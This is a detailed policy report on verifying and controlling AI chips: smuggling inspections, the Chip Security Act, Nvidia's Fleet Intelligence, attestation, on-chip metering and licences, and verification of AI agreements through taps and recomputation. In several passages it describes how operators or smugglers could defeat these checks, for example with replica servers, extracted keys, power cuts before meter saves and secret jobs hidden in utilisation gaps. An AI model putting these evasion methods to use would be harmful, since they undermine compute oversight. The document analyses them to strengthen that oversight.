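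According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the alleged conspirators prepared for inspections by replacing the missing machines with non-working replica servers and attaching manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to them. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong. During one inspection, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

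Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm in advance who will meet them, look for signs of tampering on labels, and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a sample of chips and have each produce a signed statement of its identity, which a replica without the right key could not do. Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be on the premises, but the US government's export records only show how many a company has received over time. Only data centres in one special licensing programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

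Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel. Fixed cameras can watch the equipment continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras do at nuclear sites, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives directions. In both cases the owner might substitute AI-generated video. To make this harder, the auditor can ask for unplanned actions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, and can require cameras that sign their footage. Fixed cameras can also watch one another, so anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

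In a random return request, an official picks a chip's serial number at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The probability of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the fraction missing and *n* is the number of requests. With 60 requests, that probability is 95% if smugglers have taken 5% of a large site's chips, and 45% if they have taken 1%.

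Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to the work data centres already do when chips fail. That is true of very large fleets, but at a site with 10,000 chips and 45 ordinary replacements a year, 60 returns would more than double the number of removals. The deadline is also less strict than it sounds, because a smuggler could fly a single chip from southern China to Malaysia within a day and then hand it to the delivery company. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number, so the proposal would start in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

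| Check | What a pass shows | How a cheat might respond | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The sampled chips were there that day | Install replicas, copy labels | High |
| Fixed cameras | The equipment in view has stayed in place | Substitute false video | Medium |
| Guided video tour | The sampled chips appeared to be there that day | Stage a room, alter the video | Medium |
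| Random return | The owner could deliver the chip within a day or two | Fly it back, swap serial numbers | High |
| Timed reply | A device with the chip's key was within a certain distance | Extract the key, exploit allowances for slow networks | High |

These ratings are the paper's own judgements, and it recommends combining the checks. Regular timing checks would identify suspicious sites, video would be used for a second look, and inspectors would visit any that still seemed suspicious. In the Super Micro case, timing checks could have exposed the replicas, which had no working chips to sign a reply. A visit could have shown whether servers that didn't reply were just unplugged.

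### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Congress has since tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which has become law every year for half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while the Senate's version stalled. By November the Senate's text included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

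After Senator Scott's approval, all three are set to go into the final package with what Eastland's unnamed sources called minimal changes. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it.

The Act would not necessarily lead to landmark servers. The March version requires mechanisms that verify location using techniques "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, but it doesn't specify which techniques. Huizenga's June amendment accepted audits and company records as well as timing, and Eastland describes the final measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measure, has described it as tagging every chip that leaves the country so that officials can tell where it goes. If Commerce chose inventory monitoring, that might satisfy the law without tagging any chips, but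 officials would learn that a chip was missing only at the next count.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started requiring some customers to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, before Congress has made it do so. The requirement, announced on 30 November 2026, applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", Nvidia's term for foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. These customers will use the tool in BIS audits. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

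When Nvidia released the tool, participation was voluntary. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool was therefore unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to take part. In early November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that this gave Nvidia leverage because partners receive its public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips.

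The tool works through an *agent*, a small program that the customer installs on its servers. The agent collects data on temperature, power consumption, faults and use, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service can also check signed statements from the chips to confirm that the chips are genuine and correctly configured, as Nvidia describes in its technical introduction. The software cannot switch a chip off.

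TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced a start date or said how it will verify location during an audit. Reuters reported in late 2025 that Nvidia had a way to estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with the company's servers. If the audits instead relied on a location the customer typed in, they would not independently check where the chip was.

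Older chips may be harder to check. The agent runs on three generations of Nvidia chips, but according to TecnoAndroid, the signed statements are available only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. The H100 prototype suggests that Hopper chips could sign replies too, if Nvidia chose to support it.

The larger weakness is that smugglers do not install the software, so a stolen or resold chip never appears in the system. Somebody has to compare the chips that report with the chips that Nvidia sold, and the figure of 100,000 GPUs counts only the chips that report. Nvidia has also published no penalties or enforcement procedure for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

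Nvidia's existing counts have not satisfied investigators either. Before Commerce restricted Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Nvidia's dealings with the company by saying Nvidia had studied its deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the count may well have been accurate, but Nvidia was checking on its own customer. Even knowing exactly where the chips were would not show who was using them, because a Chinese company can rent them over the internet.

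### The industry's objections

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association and repeats the industry's complaint that chip tracking is untested and may be infeasible. In 1998 the former congressman voted for a law that reclassified commercial satellites as munitions to keep American technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, which damaged the American industry. He fears that the new rules would make buyers of AI chips also turn away from American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

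The objection that location checks are infeasible is weaker than it was. The Act limits Commerce to feasible techniques, researchers have located rented GPUs to within tens of kilometres, and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, now promises to verify its customers' locations. It is fairer to call the checks untested, because no published timing experiment has pitted a landmark network against a smuggler trying to defeat it, and no one has shown that Fleet Intelligence would detect such a smuggler.

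The argument about lost sales is harder to settle. The 1998 rules made satellites difficult to export, whereas a location check applies to a sale that the government has already allowed. Limits on which American chips Chinese companies may buy have probably contributed more to Huawei's growth in China than any tracking has. Still, a foreign buyer might reasonably dislike equipment that reports to an American company for American audits, and could choose a supplier that requires less reporting.

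The bill's sponsors answer mainly by pointing to smuggling. They renewed their calls for the chip bills in November as scrutiny of Nvidia's links to Megaspeed grew, and Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the Act with Huizenga, urged colleagues to pass it. IAPS answers the objection more directly, with a commercial argument. If officials could check that chips stayed where buyers promised to keep them, the United States would have less need to ban sales to whole countries or require a licence for each sale. Location checks could then increase exports, but only if the government relaxed other controls in return, and the March version of the Act and Huizenga's amendment leave that decision to later officials.

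## Chips that can prove or limit what they run

A location check can't detect that a chip at its approved site is training an unreported model, and regulators mostly have only the developer's own figure for training compute. Some researchers therefore want chips to count their operations and sign the total, or to slow down after an authorised amount. They call such features, in or around an AI chip, *hardware-enabled mechanisms*. Today's data-centre chips already contain several of the necessary parts, which manufacturers added for other reasons.

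### From a secret key to a signed report

All of these designs depend on attestation. Producing a signed statement that a verifier can trust takes several steps:

1. *Key.* The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. *Secure boot.* When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature on the firmware. It loads only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and records a hash of it.
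3. *Trusted execution environment (TEE).* The chip runs selected code in a protected area, which the machine's operating system and its owner are not supposed to be able to read or change.
4. *Report.* The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes and its security settings.
5. *Check.* The verifier confirms the certificate and the signature, then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

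Suppose an owner writes firmware that counts only half of a chip's operations. Secure boot should reject it, because the manufacturer never signed it. If the owner instead installs an old signed version with a known fault, secure boot may accept it, but the hash in the report will show that the old version is running.

The report shows which software the chip loaded, but not whether that software is free of faults or what the owner computed with it. Proving that a training run left out a particular dataset, for example, would require software in the TEE to examine the data and sign the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a 2024 assessment that nobody could yet make such detailed checks without seeing the customer's code or data.

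Nvidia's H100 GPU has a key fused in at manufacture, secure boot and its own TEE. A second TEE, in the server's main processor, checks the GPU's reports. The H100 also has circuits that encrypt data travelling between the GPU and that processor, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, so that a hospital, for example, can rent a GPU without exposing patient records to the cloud company or its other customers.

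In the cloud, the likely attacker works through software, but when a regulator wants to check a chip's owner, the potential attacker is the owner, who may have the chip on its own premises for years. A RAND report quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". TEEs have a mixed record even against software attacks, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, an earlier Intel TEE.

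Researchers with physical access to current server hardware have extracted its attestation keys at low cost. Intel places such attacks outside its threat model, so it does not claim to prevent them. This exclusion is defensible for a cloud company that guards its own building but a serious problem for a regulator, because anyone who holds the key can sign a false report.

Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key by having each chip generate its own key internally. Nobody at the factory then handles a copy, and a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only one chip. Verifiers can keep a list of revoked keys and investigate any chip identity that appears in two places at once. They should also treat a signed report as one piece of evidence and have inspectors examine some of the chips for tampering.

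Scale is another difficulty, because a large training run uses thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that GPU TEEs protect work on only one chip at a time. This claim comes from an earlier report, which predicted that Nvidia would add support for several chips in its next generation. Nvidia has released two generations since Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, so newer chips may not have this limit.

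### Counting operations on the chip

The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory transfers and traffic with other chips. Engineers use these *performance counters* to find out why a program is slow. The user can reset them, so a regulator could not rely on them. A secure meter would count the same things, but the owner could not reset it, and the TEE would sign its readings.

The meter must also keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory does this, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so a chip that performs hundreds of trillions of operations a second can't save the total after each one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save and keep most operations from being counted. Another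 option is to round the total up every time the chip starts, which would remove the incentive to cut the power but overstate the total for owners who have real power failures.

Even an accurate total from a meter would not give a regulator the legal count, because it would not show which operations trained a new model, which repeated earlier work to save memory and which answered a customer's question. The regulator would also need evidence about the workload.

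Regulators would also need to know that they had readings from every chip in the run. If a developer with a legal count of 1.2 × 10²⁵ left out a fifth of its chips, the count would appear as 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold. Meters are therefore much more useful alongside a reliable record of which chips were connected to one another.

### A licence that runs out

*Offline licensing* uses the meter to limit how much a chip can compute. The chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence, a small signed file that allows a certain amount of computation. The chip can check the file without contacting the authority that issued it, so the system would suit data centres that keep their AI chips off the internet.

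Suppose the authority issues a licence for 10²¹ FLOP to a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The licence lasts:

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number, the budget and the authority's signature. When the owner loads it, the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, which prevents the owner from forging a licence. The identity number prevents the owner from copying one licence to many chips. To prevent reuse, the chip accepts only a licence number higher than the last.

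The chip then adds 10²¹ operations to its allowance, and the meter counts down. If no new licence arrives within 29 days, the chip slows itself down. In a version RAND described, it drops to 1% of its normal performance, so the next 10²¹ operations would take almost eight years.

An owner could try to stockpile licences and keep using them after the authority stopped issuing more. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not slow down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that corrects for changes in temperature and pressure and triggers protective measures, such as deleting keys, if its sensors detect something abnormal.

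Licences with smaller budgets let an authority act sooner but require more renewals. With 29-day licences, 100,000 chips would need about 1.26 million licences a year. Computers can easily sign that many, but a late licence could interrupt a training run across thousands of chips.

The choice of meter also affects the limit. James Petrie, who has published several licensing designs, favours counting *clock cycles*, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and hard to falsify. But they measure arithmetic only indirectly. If the authority assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the owner's software achieved 5 × 10¹⁴ at the same clock speed, the chip would perform 1.25 × 10²¹ operations before the licence ran out, instead of the intended 10²¹.

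Intel already sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock features on some of its server processors. This shows that the basic idea works commercially, but a smuggler or a government would have more reason to attack the chip than a customer avoiding a fee.

For stronger protection, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would check licences separately and disable an essential circuit when the allowance ran out. He estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this estimate too tight to leave much room for the defences against physical attack that each block would also need. Even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the transistors, so space seems less of an obstacle than the design work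 and power the blocks need.

A limit on each chip does not limit the size of a model. Ten thousand chips with one licence each could together perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, in 29 days. Twenty thousand chips could do it in half the time, using half of each licence. The same licences would also cover thousands of small, unrelated jobs. To restrict only large training runs, the authority would have to control how many chips can work together.

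### Limits on connections between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so restricting their connections is one way to limit the size of a training run. In a *fixed set*, the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The US government once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for outside traffic. Alternatively, chips could verify one another's identities before exchanging data, and each could have a maximum number of partners that only a regulator could raise.

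A fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain because technicians have to replace chips that fail. An adjustable limit avoids that problem, but somebody has to decide which component enforces it. Network switches and individual chips can detect only their immediate neighbours. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the owner controls it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and limiting which chips receive the keys. Encryption would also help protect a model's weights from theft, so manufacturers may have commercial reasons to add the necessary circuits.

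New training methods are a greater threat to these limits. Suppose two groups of chips are training copies of a model with 200 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full update is 400 gigabytes and takes nearly seven minutes to send at 1 gigabyte per second. That is much too slow if the groups exchange updates every few seconds. But INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that a startup trained on computers across several continents, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a seven-minute transfer would add less than a fifth to the training time, and several chips could each send part of it.

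It is unclear whether such methods can match conventional training for the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other scientific computing. Without one, a regulator would have to guess where to set the limit.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything the chip connects to, with both sealed inside a protective enclosure. It would monitor the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip and sign records of them. Because it could run different programs, a regulator could change the rule without replacing the hardware.

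The records could include the amount of compute used and hashes of the training data. They could also support a claim that something did not happen, such as a large undeclared training run. If a cluster could have performed at most 10²⁵ operations in a month and the signed records account for 9.9 × 10²⁴, an undeclared run on those chips could have used no more than 10²³ operations that month.

Putting the security functions in one place makes them easier to protect, but a single successful attack would defeat all of them. Inspecting all the traffic could also slow the AI chip, and nobody has published a measurement of how much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats FlexHEGs as a kind of network tap, a device outside the AI chip that intercepts its communications. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would require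 new hardware around the chip.

The enclosure is a difficult engineering problem in itself. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several standards of protection:

- *Tamper-proof* hardware withstands every attacker who matters.
- *Tamper-resistant* hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of them.
- *Tamper-evident* hardware may not prevent an attack, but it leaves a trace that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply.
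- *Tamper-respondent* hardware reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys.

One type of enclosure surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine conductors and erases the keys if someone disturbs the mesh. The sensors need power, so an attacker might wait until the chip is unpowered in transit or storage, though a battery would help. Another option is to derive the key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure, so that opening it would destroy the key even with the power off. Some researchers have proposed destroying the chip as well, using a thin layer of reactive particles that burns when triggered.

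Manufacturers already protect smart cards and payment terminals against tampering, but those devices use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps intruders out must still let heat escape. It would also keep out repair technicians. False alarms could be expensive, because each one could put a working chip out of service. If each enclosure had one false alarm every 100 years on average, a site with 10,000 enclosures would have about 100 a year.

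*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't need perfect protection. Companies that want to avoid a fee or a report would mostly try software attacks, which signed firmware can largely stop. Well-funded criminal groups could buy laboratory tools and attack selected chips. A government could take individual chips apart, but doing this to thousands would cost too much. According to the paper, the more serious danger is a hidden flaw that a government inserts during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it. The paper recommends making evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and making government attempts detectable.

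Tamper evidence works only if an inspector can examine the chip and the owner fears being caught. Both may be true of a company or government that has agreed to be inspected, but nobody would check a smuggler's chips in a country that refuses inspections. A licence meant to disable smuggled chips therefore needs much stronger physical protection than a meter in a cooperative data centre.

### How ready the designs are

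*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates each of its 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Its summary lists eight as currently deployable in at least some form, including cloud billing records, physical inspections and export controls. None of the eight requires a new feature in the chip. The mechanisms that do are further away:

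| Mechanism | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that uses today's commercial TEEs | Near-term | Manufacturers designed them for clouds, not hostile owners |
| Attestation secure against a hostile owner | Requires R&D | Physical attacks |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Users can reset existing counters |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Long development, physical attacks |
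| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Enclosure, possible loss of speed |
| Connection limits built into chips | Speculative | Training methods that need little communication |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically | National sovereignty |
| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, no agreed way to manage the keys |

The paper takes its estimate of how long on-chip metering would take from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the metering, and it would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, metering would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

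O'Gara and colleagues say that major changes to chip design could take several years to reach production, so they prefer firmware updates and add-on devices for existing chips. They warn that every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without the new features. They assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, so most of today's chips would probably be out of service before the new ones became common.

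The two papers broadly agree, but they are not independent. Both draw on the 2024 report, and O'Gara's co-authors include Petrie and Gabriel Kulp, whose designs *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a licensing design of Petrie's that relies mainly on firmware, which could arrive much sooner than new circuits. They leave open whether existing secure boot could protect such a system from a determined owner. A government could probably get a weak version fairly soon, but a strong one would probably take most of a decade.

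Working examples are scarce. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated secure meters, hardware off-switches and FlexHEGs as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. The closest working systems do less. For example, one rudimentary prototype checks an H100's location by timing its signed replies. Baker and colleagues list funding as an open challenge and suggest that AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could provide it. They also propose pilot programmes and a NIST contest in which outsiders try to break the designs.

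### Foster's operating licences

Congress may have to consider operating licences before the hardware is ready. Representative Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, has long wanted such licences. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, deals only with tracking, so officials who discovered that a chip had been diverted would still be unable to disable it.

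Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relayed his interview with MIT Technology Review. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, which would have to verify the licence before connecting. The plan, as reported, leaves open who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether the rule would apply to chips already in use. A single check at start-up would be simpler than a metered licence, but it would let a chip run until its next restart. Manufacturers would need time to design any new circuits, so a law that took effect quickly would have to rely on firmware.

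### The backdoor dispute

Critics call remote limits a backdoor, a way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August it argued that no chip should have a built-in backdoor or kill switch, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit one too. It did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to use. Fleet Intelligence began as optional monitoring software. Nvidia now requires some customers to install it, but the software still can't switch off a chip.

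The objection has an American precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting authorised officials listen to them. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. An operating licence differs because it limits how much a chip can do without revealing what the chip is doing. O'Gara and colleagues still consider the comparison a fair warning. They acknowledge that a government could misuse control over chips, and that attackers who wanted to disrupt legitimate work would target the monitoring agency.

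Supporters can reply that a licensing system, unlike a backdoor, need not be secret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the mechanism's design so that buyers can see exactly what it does. But publishing the design would not reduce the issuer's power over the chip. Buyers would also need to know that the finished chip matched the published design, and Baker and colleagues list that check as an unsolved problem.

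An offline licence avoids one of the dangers Nvidia described. The owner loads the file, so the chip doesn't need to accept commands from outside, and a hacker has no remote switch to take over. The issuer can still stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence. In the worked example, a chip running at full speed would throttle within 29 days. A hacker who shut down the issuing service for long enough could throttle every chip that depended on it.

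Another proposal is to share the power among several governments. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, and Petrie has proposed licences that need approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. Suppose the group has five governments. If all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, three governments must refuse before the chips shut down. If all five must agree before a chip is disabled, any one of them can block action against a violator. A country that buys chips would presumably want to know which rule applies and whether it has a vote.

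*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses doubt that engineering alone can settle the dispute. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would include hardware that could automatically or remotely shut down clusters above a certain size. The paper concedes that not all of this hardware is ready. Governments that depend on foreign chips have good reason to worry about who would control the button.

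O'Gara and colleagues propose the same bargain that IAPS proposes for location checks, in which buyers accept reliable controls in return for fewer bans on sales to whole countries. But the H20 complaint came before any US law required even a location check, which suggests that the mere prospect of such controls can make buyers suspicious. A chip that only measured and reported its work would be easier to accept, because nobody would gain the power to turn it off. But reporting alone would not achieve the aim of Foster's licences, which is to stop smuggled chips from working.

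## Verifying what a data centre computes

Chips that securely meter and sign their own work are years away, so for now a verifier needs another way to find out what a data centre is computing. The operator could show an inspector its code, data and weights, but these are the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a rival government would want to copy them. The verifier needs to learn whether the operator is following a rule on training or use, and ideally should learn nothing else.

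Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an earlier version has passed certain safety tests. Each side declares its large data centres and the work they do. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper for RAND deals with agreements of this kind, split the verifier's job into four checks:

- The operator really did the computing it declared.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rule.
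- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- There are no large undeclared data centres.

A violator has to evade only one of these checks. If three would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time, a sensible violator would choose to evade the fourth, and the whole system would catch violations little more than 20% of the time. The checks also apply only to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small model, or a few running copies of a dangerous one, could escape them all.

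To keep secrets safe, the operator would send its declarations to equipment that both sides trust. One version is a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers in a guarded building. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust their results. The operator controls the building, blocks radio signals, checks that nobody carries out a storage device, and lets little more than a verdict leave.

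### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks:

| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code, models and data, through records the chip signs | Work on chips that lack the features or that someone has broken into | Common in weak forms, unlikely to withstand a government |
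| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that stays behind the tap, encrypted traffic | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Hidden jobs smaller than the measurement error | The sensors can be simple, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A violation by a small, loyal group | Could start soon |
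| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | People who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Well-guarded projects | In use for other agreements |

A chip's own security features give the clearest evidence of what it is computing, but that evidence comes from the same chip that is being checked. If researchers found a flaw in the circuits after manufacture, a software update might not repair it, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in service. However, they provide only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing, and fitting one to every data-centre chip would take millions of devices.

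A verifier can draw the wrong conclusion from sensor readings. In the earlier worked example, a developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips in 40 days at 35% utilisation. If its engineers could achieve 45%, the job would take only 31 days. The developer could declare 40 and spend the other nine on a secret job of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To notice, the verifier would have to know how fast the declared job should have run, or how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list estimating each of these as a problem that researchers still have to solve.

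Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. These figures are rough because real employees influence one another, but they show why a violator would pick a small group and watch it closely. Automation would make this easier by reducing the number of engineers a project needs.

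People can also expose attempts to defeat the other layers. Somebody has to design the false sensor or swap the chips, and each person involved might reveal the attempt.

### Network monitoring

A network tap sits on a cable or switch and copies a random sample of the data that passes through. Engineers could put taps between racks of servers, between the servers in a rack, or between individual chips. A tap between racks is easiest to install but misses any data that stays inside a rack. A tap between chips can sample far more of the traffic, but the hardware that carries this traffic is often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so manufacturers would have to modify it.

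The volume of traffic helps distinguish training from use. Groups of chips that train the 200-billion-parameter model together have to exchange updates of 400 gigabytes. A group of 128 chips answering customers' questions at 100,000 tokens a second would send out only 0.4 megabytes of text a second, at about four bytes per token. At that rate, a single training update would take more than 11 days to send.

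The position of the tap matters here too. A large model often needs several chips even to answer a question, and those chips exchange a lot of data, so traffic within the group is heavy during both training and inference. The two differ in the traffic that crosses the group's boundary.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes using this difference to restrict training directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest a strict version of the fixed set, in which 128 chips have an outside connection limited to roughly what text requires. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site, and the verifier would not need to see any code. The isolated group could still train a model by itself, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second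 per chip it would perform only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, one twenty-fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

A limit this tight would suit a data centre that only serves text. Video needs more bandwidth, and the operator also needs a way to load new models, perhaps under supervision. From outside, much of a reinforcement learning run also closely resembles answering customers, because the model is writing attempts at tasks.

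To check more than volume, the verifier would compare the contents of the sampled messages with what the declared job should have produced. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from such messages that a cluster ran only the declared job, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. The comparison also requires unencrypted traffic or a shared key, which conflicts with encrypting traffic to protect weights from theft.

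Operators also have reason to distrust taps, since a device that reads an AI company's internal traffic would be well suited to spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design for the taps. The operator could scan every device before installing it, take a random few apart, and physically limit how much data each can send. The verifier would use tamper-evident seals and inspect a sample of them.

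### Recomputation

A verifier can also check a declared job by repeating small parts of it. Baker and colleagues call this partial re-execution, and one version for training is known as proof-of-learning. It could work as follows:

1. *Log.* During training, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals. It also records the code, the order of the training data and any random numbers the program used. The work between two saved copies is a segment.
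2. *Commitment.* The operator sends the verifier a hash of every entry in the log. The hashes don't reveal the contents, but the operator can no longer change an entry without being caught.
3. *Selection.* The verifier picks segments at random.
4. *Rerun.* The operator sends those segments to the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes, loads the weights from the start of each segment and repeats the training.
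5. *Comparison.* The cluster compares its final weights with the ones the operator saved, and reports whether they match closely enough.

The second step must come before the third, because an operator that knew in advance which segments would be selected could log those honestly and invent the rest.

The same method can check a model in use, with prompts and answers in place of training data. The operator would have to store its customers' conversations, some of them private, until the verifier had chosen which ones to check.

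A match does not rule out cheating. An operator might be able to forge a log of a run that never happened, using data or code designed to pass the rerun, and verifiers would need further tests to detect this. Network taps could help because they would record some of the messages sent during the run, and a forged log would have to agree with those records.

The trusted cluster needs trustworthy chips. If the operator's country made the original chips, they could contain a hidden flaw that lets them return whatever answer their designer wanted. The verifier could ask the operator to convert its code for a different chip, or imitate the original chip in software. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead of imitation at around 10,000 times, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

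### Why honest reruns disagree

Two chips can get slightly different answers to the same calculation even when nobody is cheating, and converting the code makes this problem worse. Chips round to a limited precision at each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and finishes with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

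An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and even how many customers' requests the chip is handling at once. Each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so small differences can grow. Shorter segments give them less time to grow but require more saved copies. If the operator divided the 40-day run into 30,000 segments of just under two minutes, the weights alone would fill about 12 petabytes.

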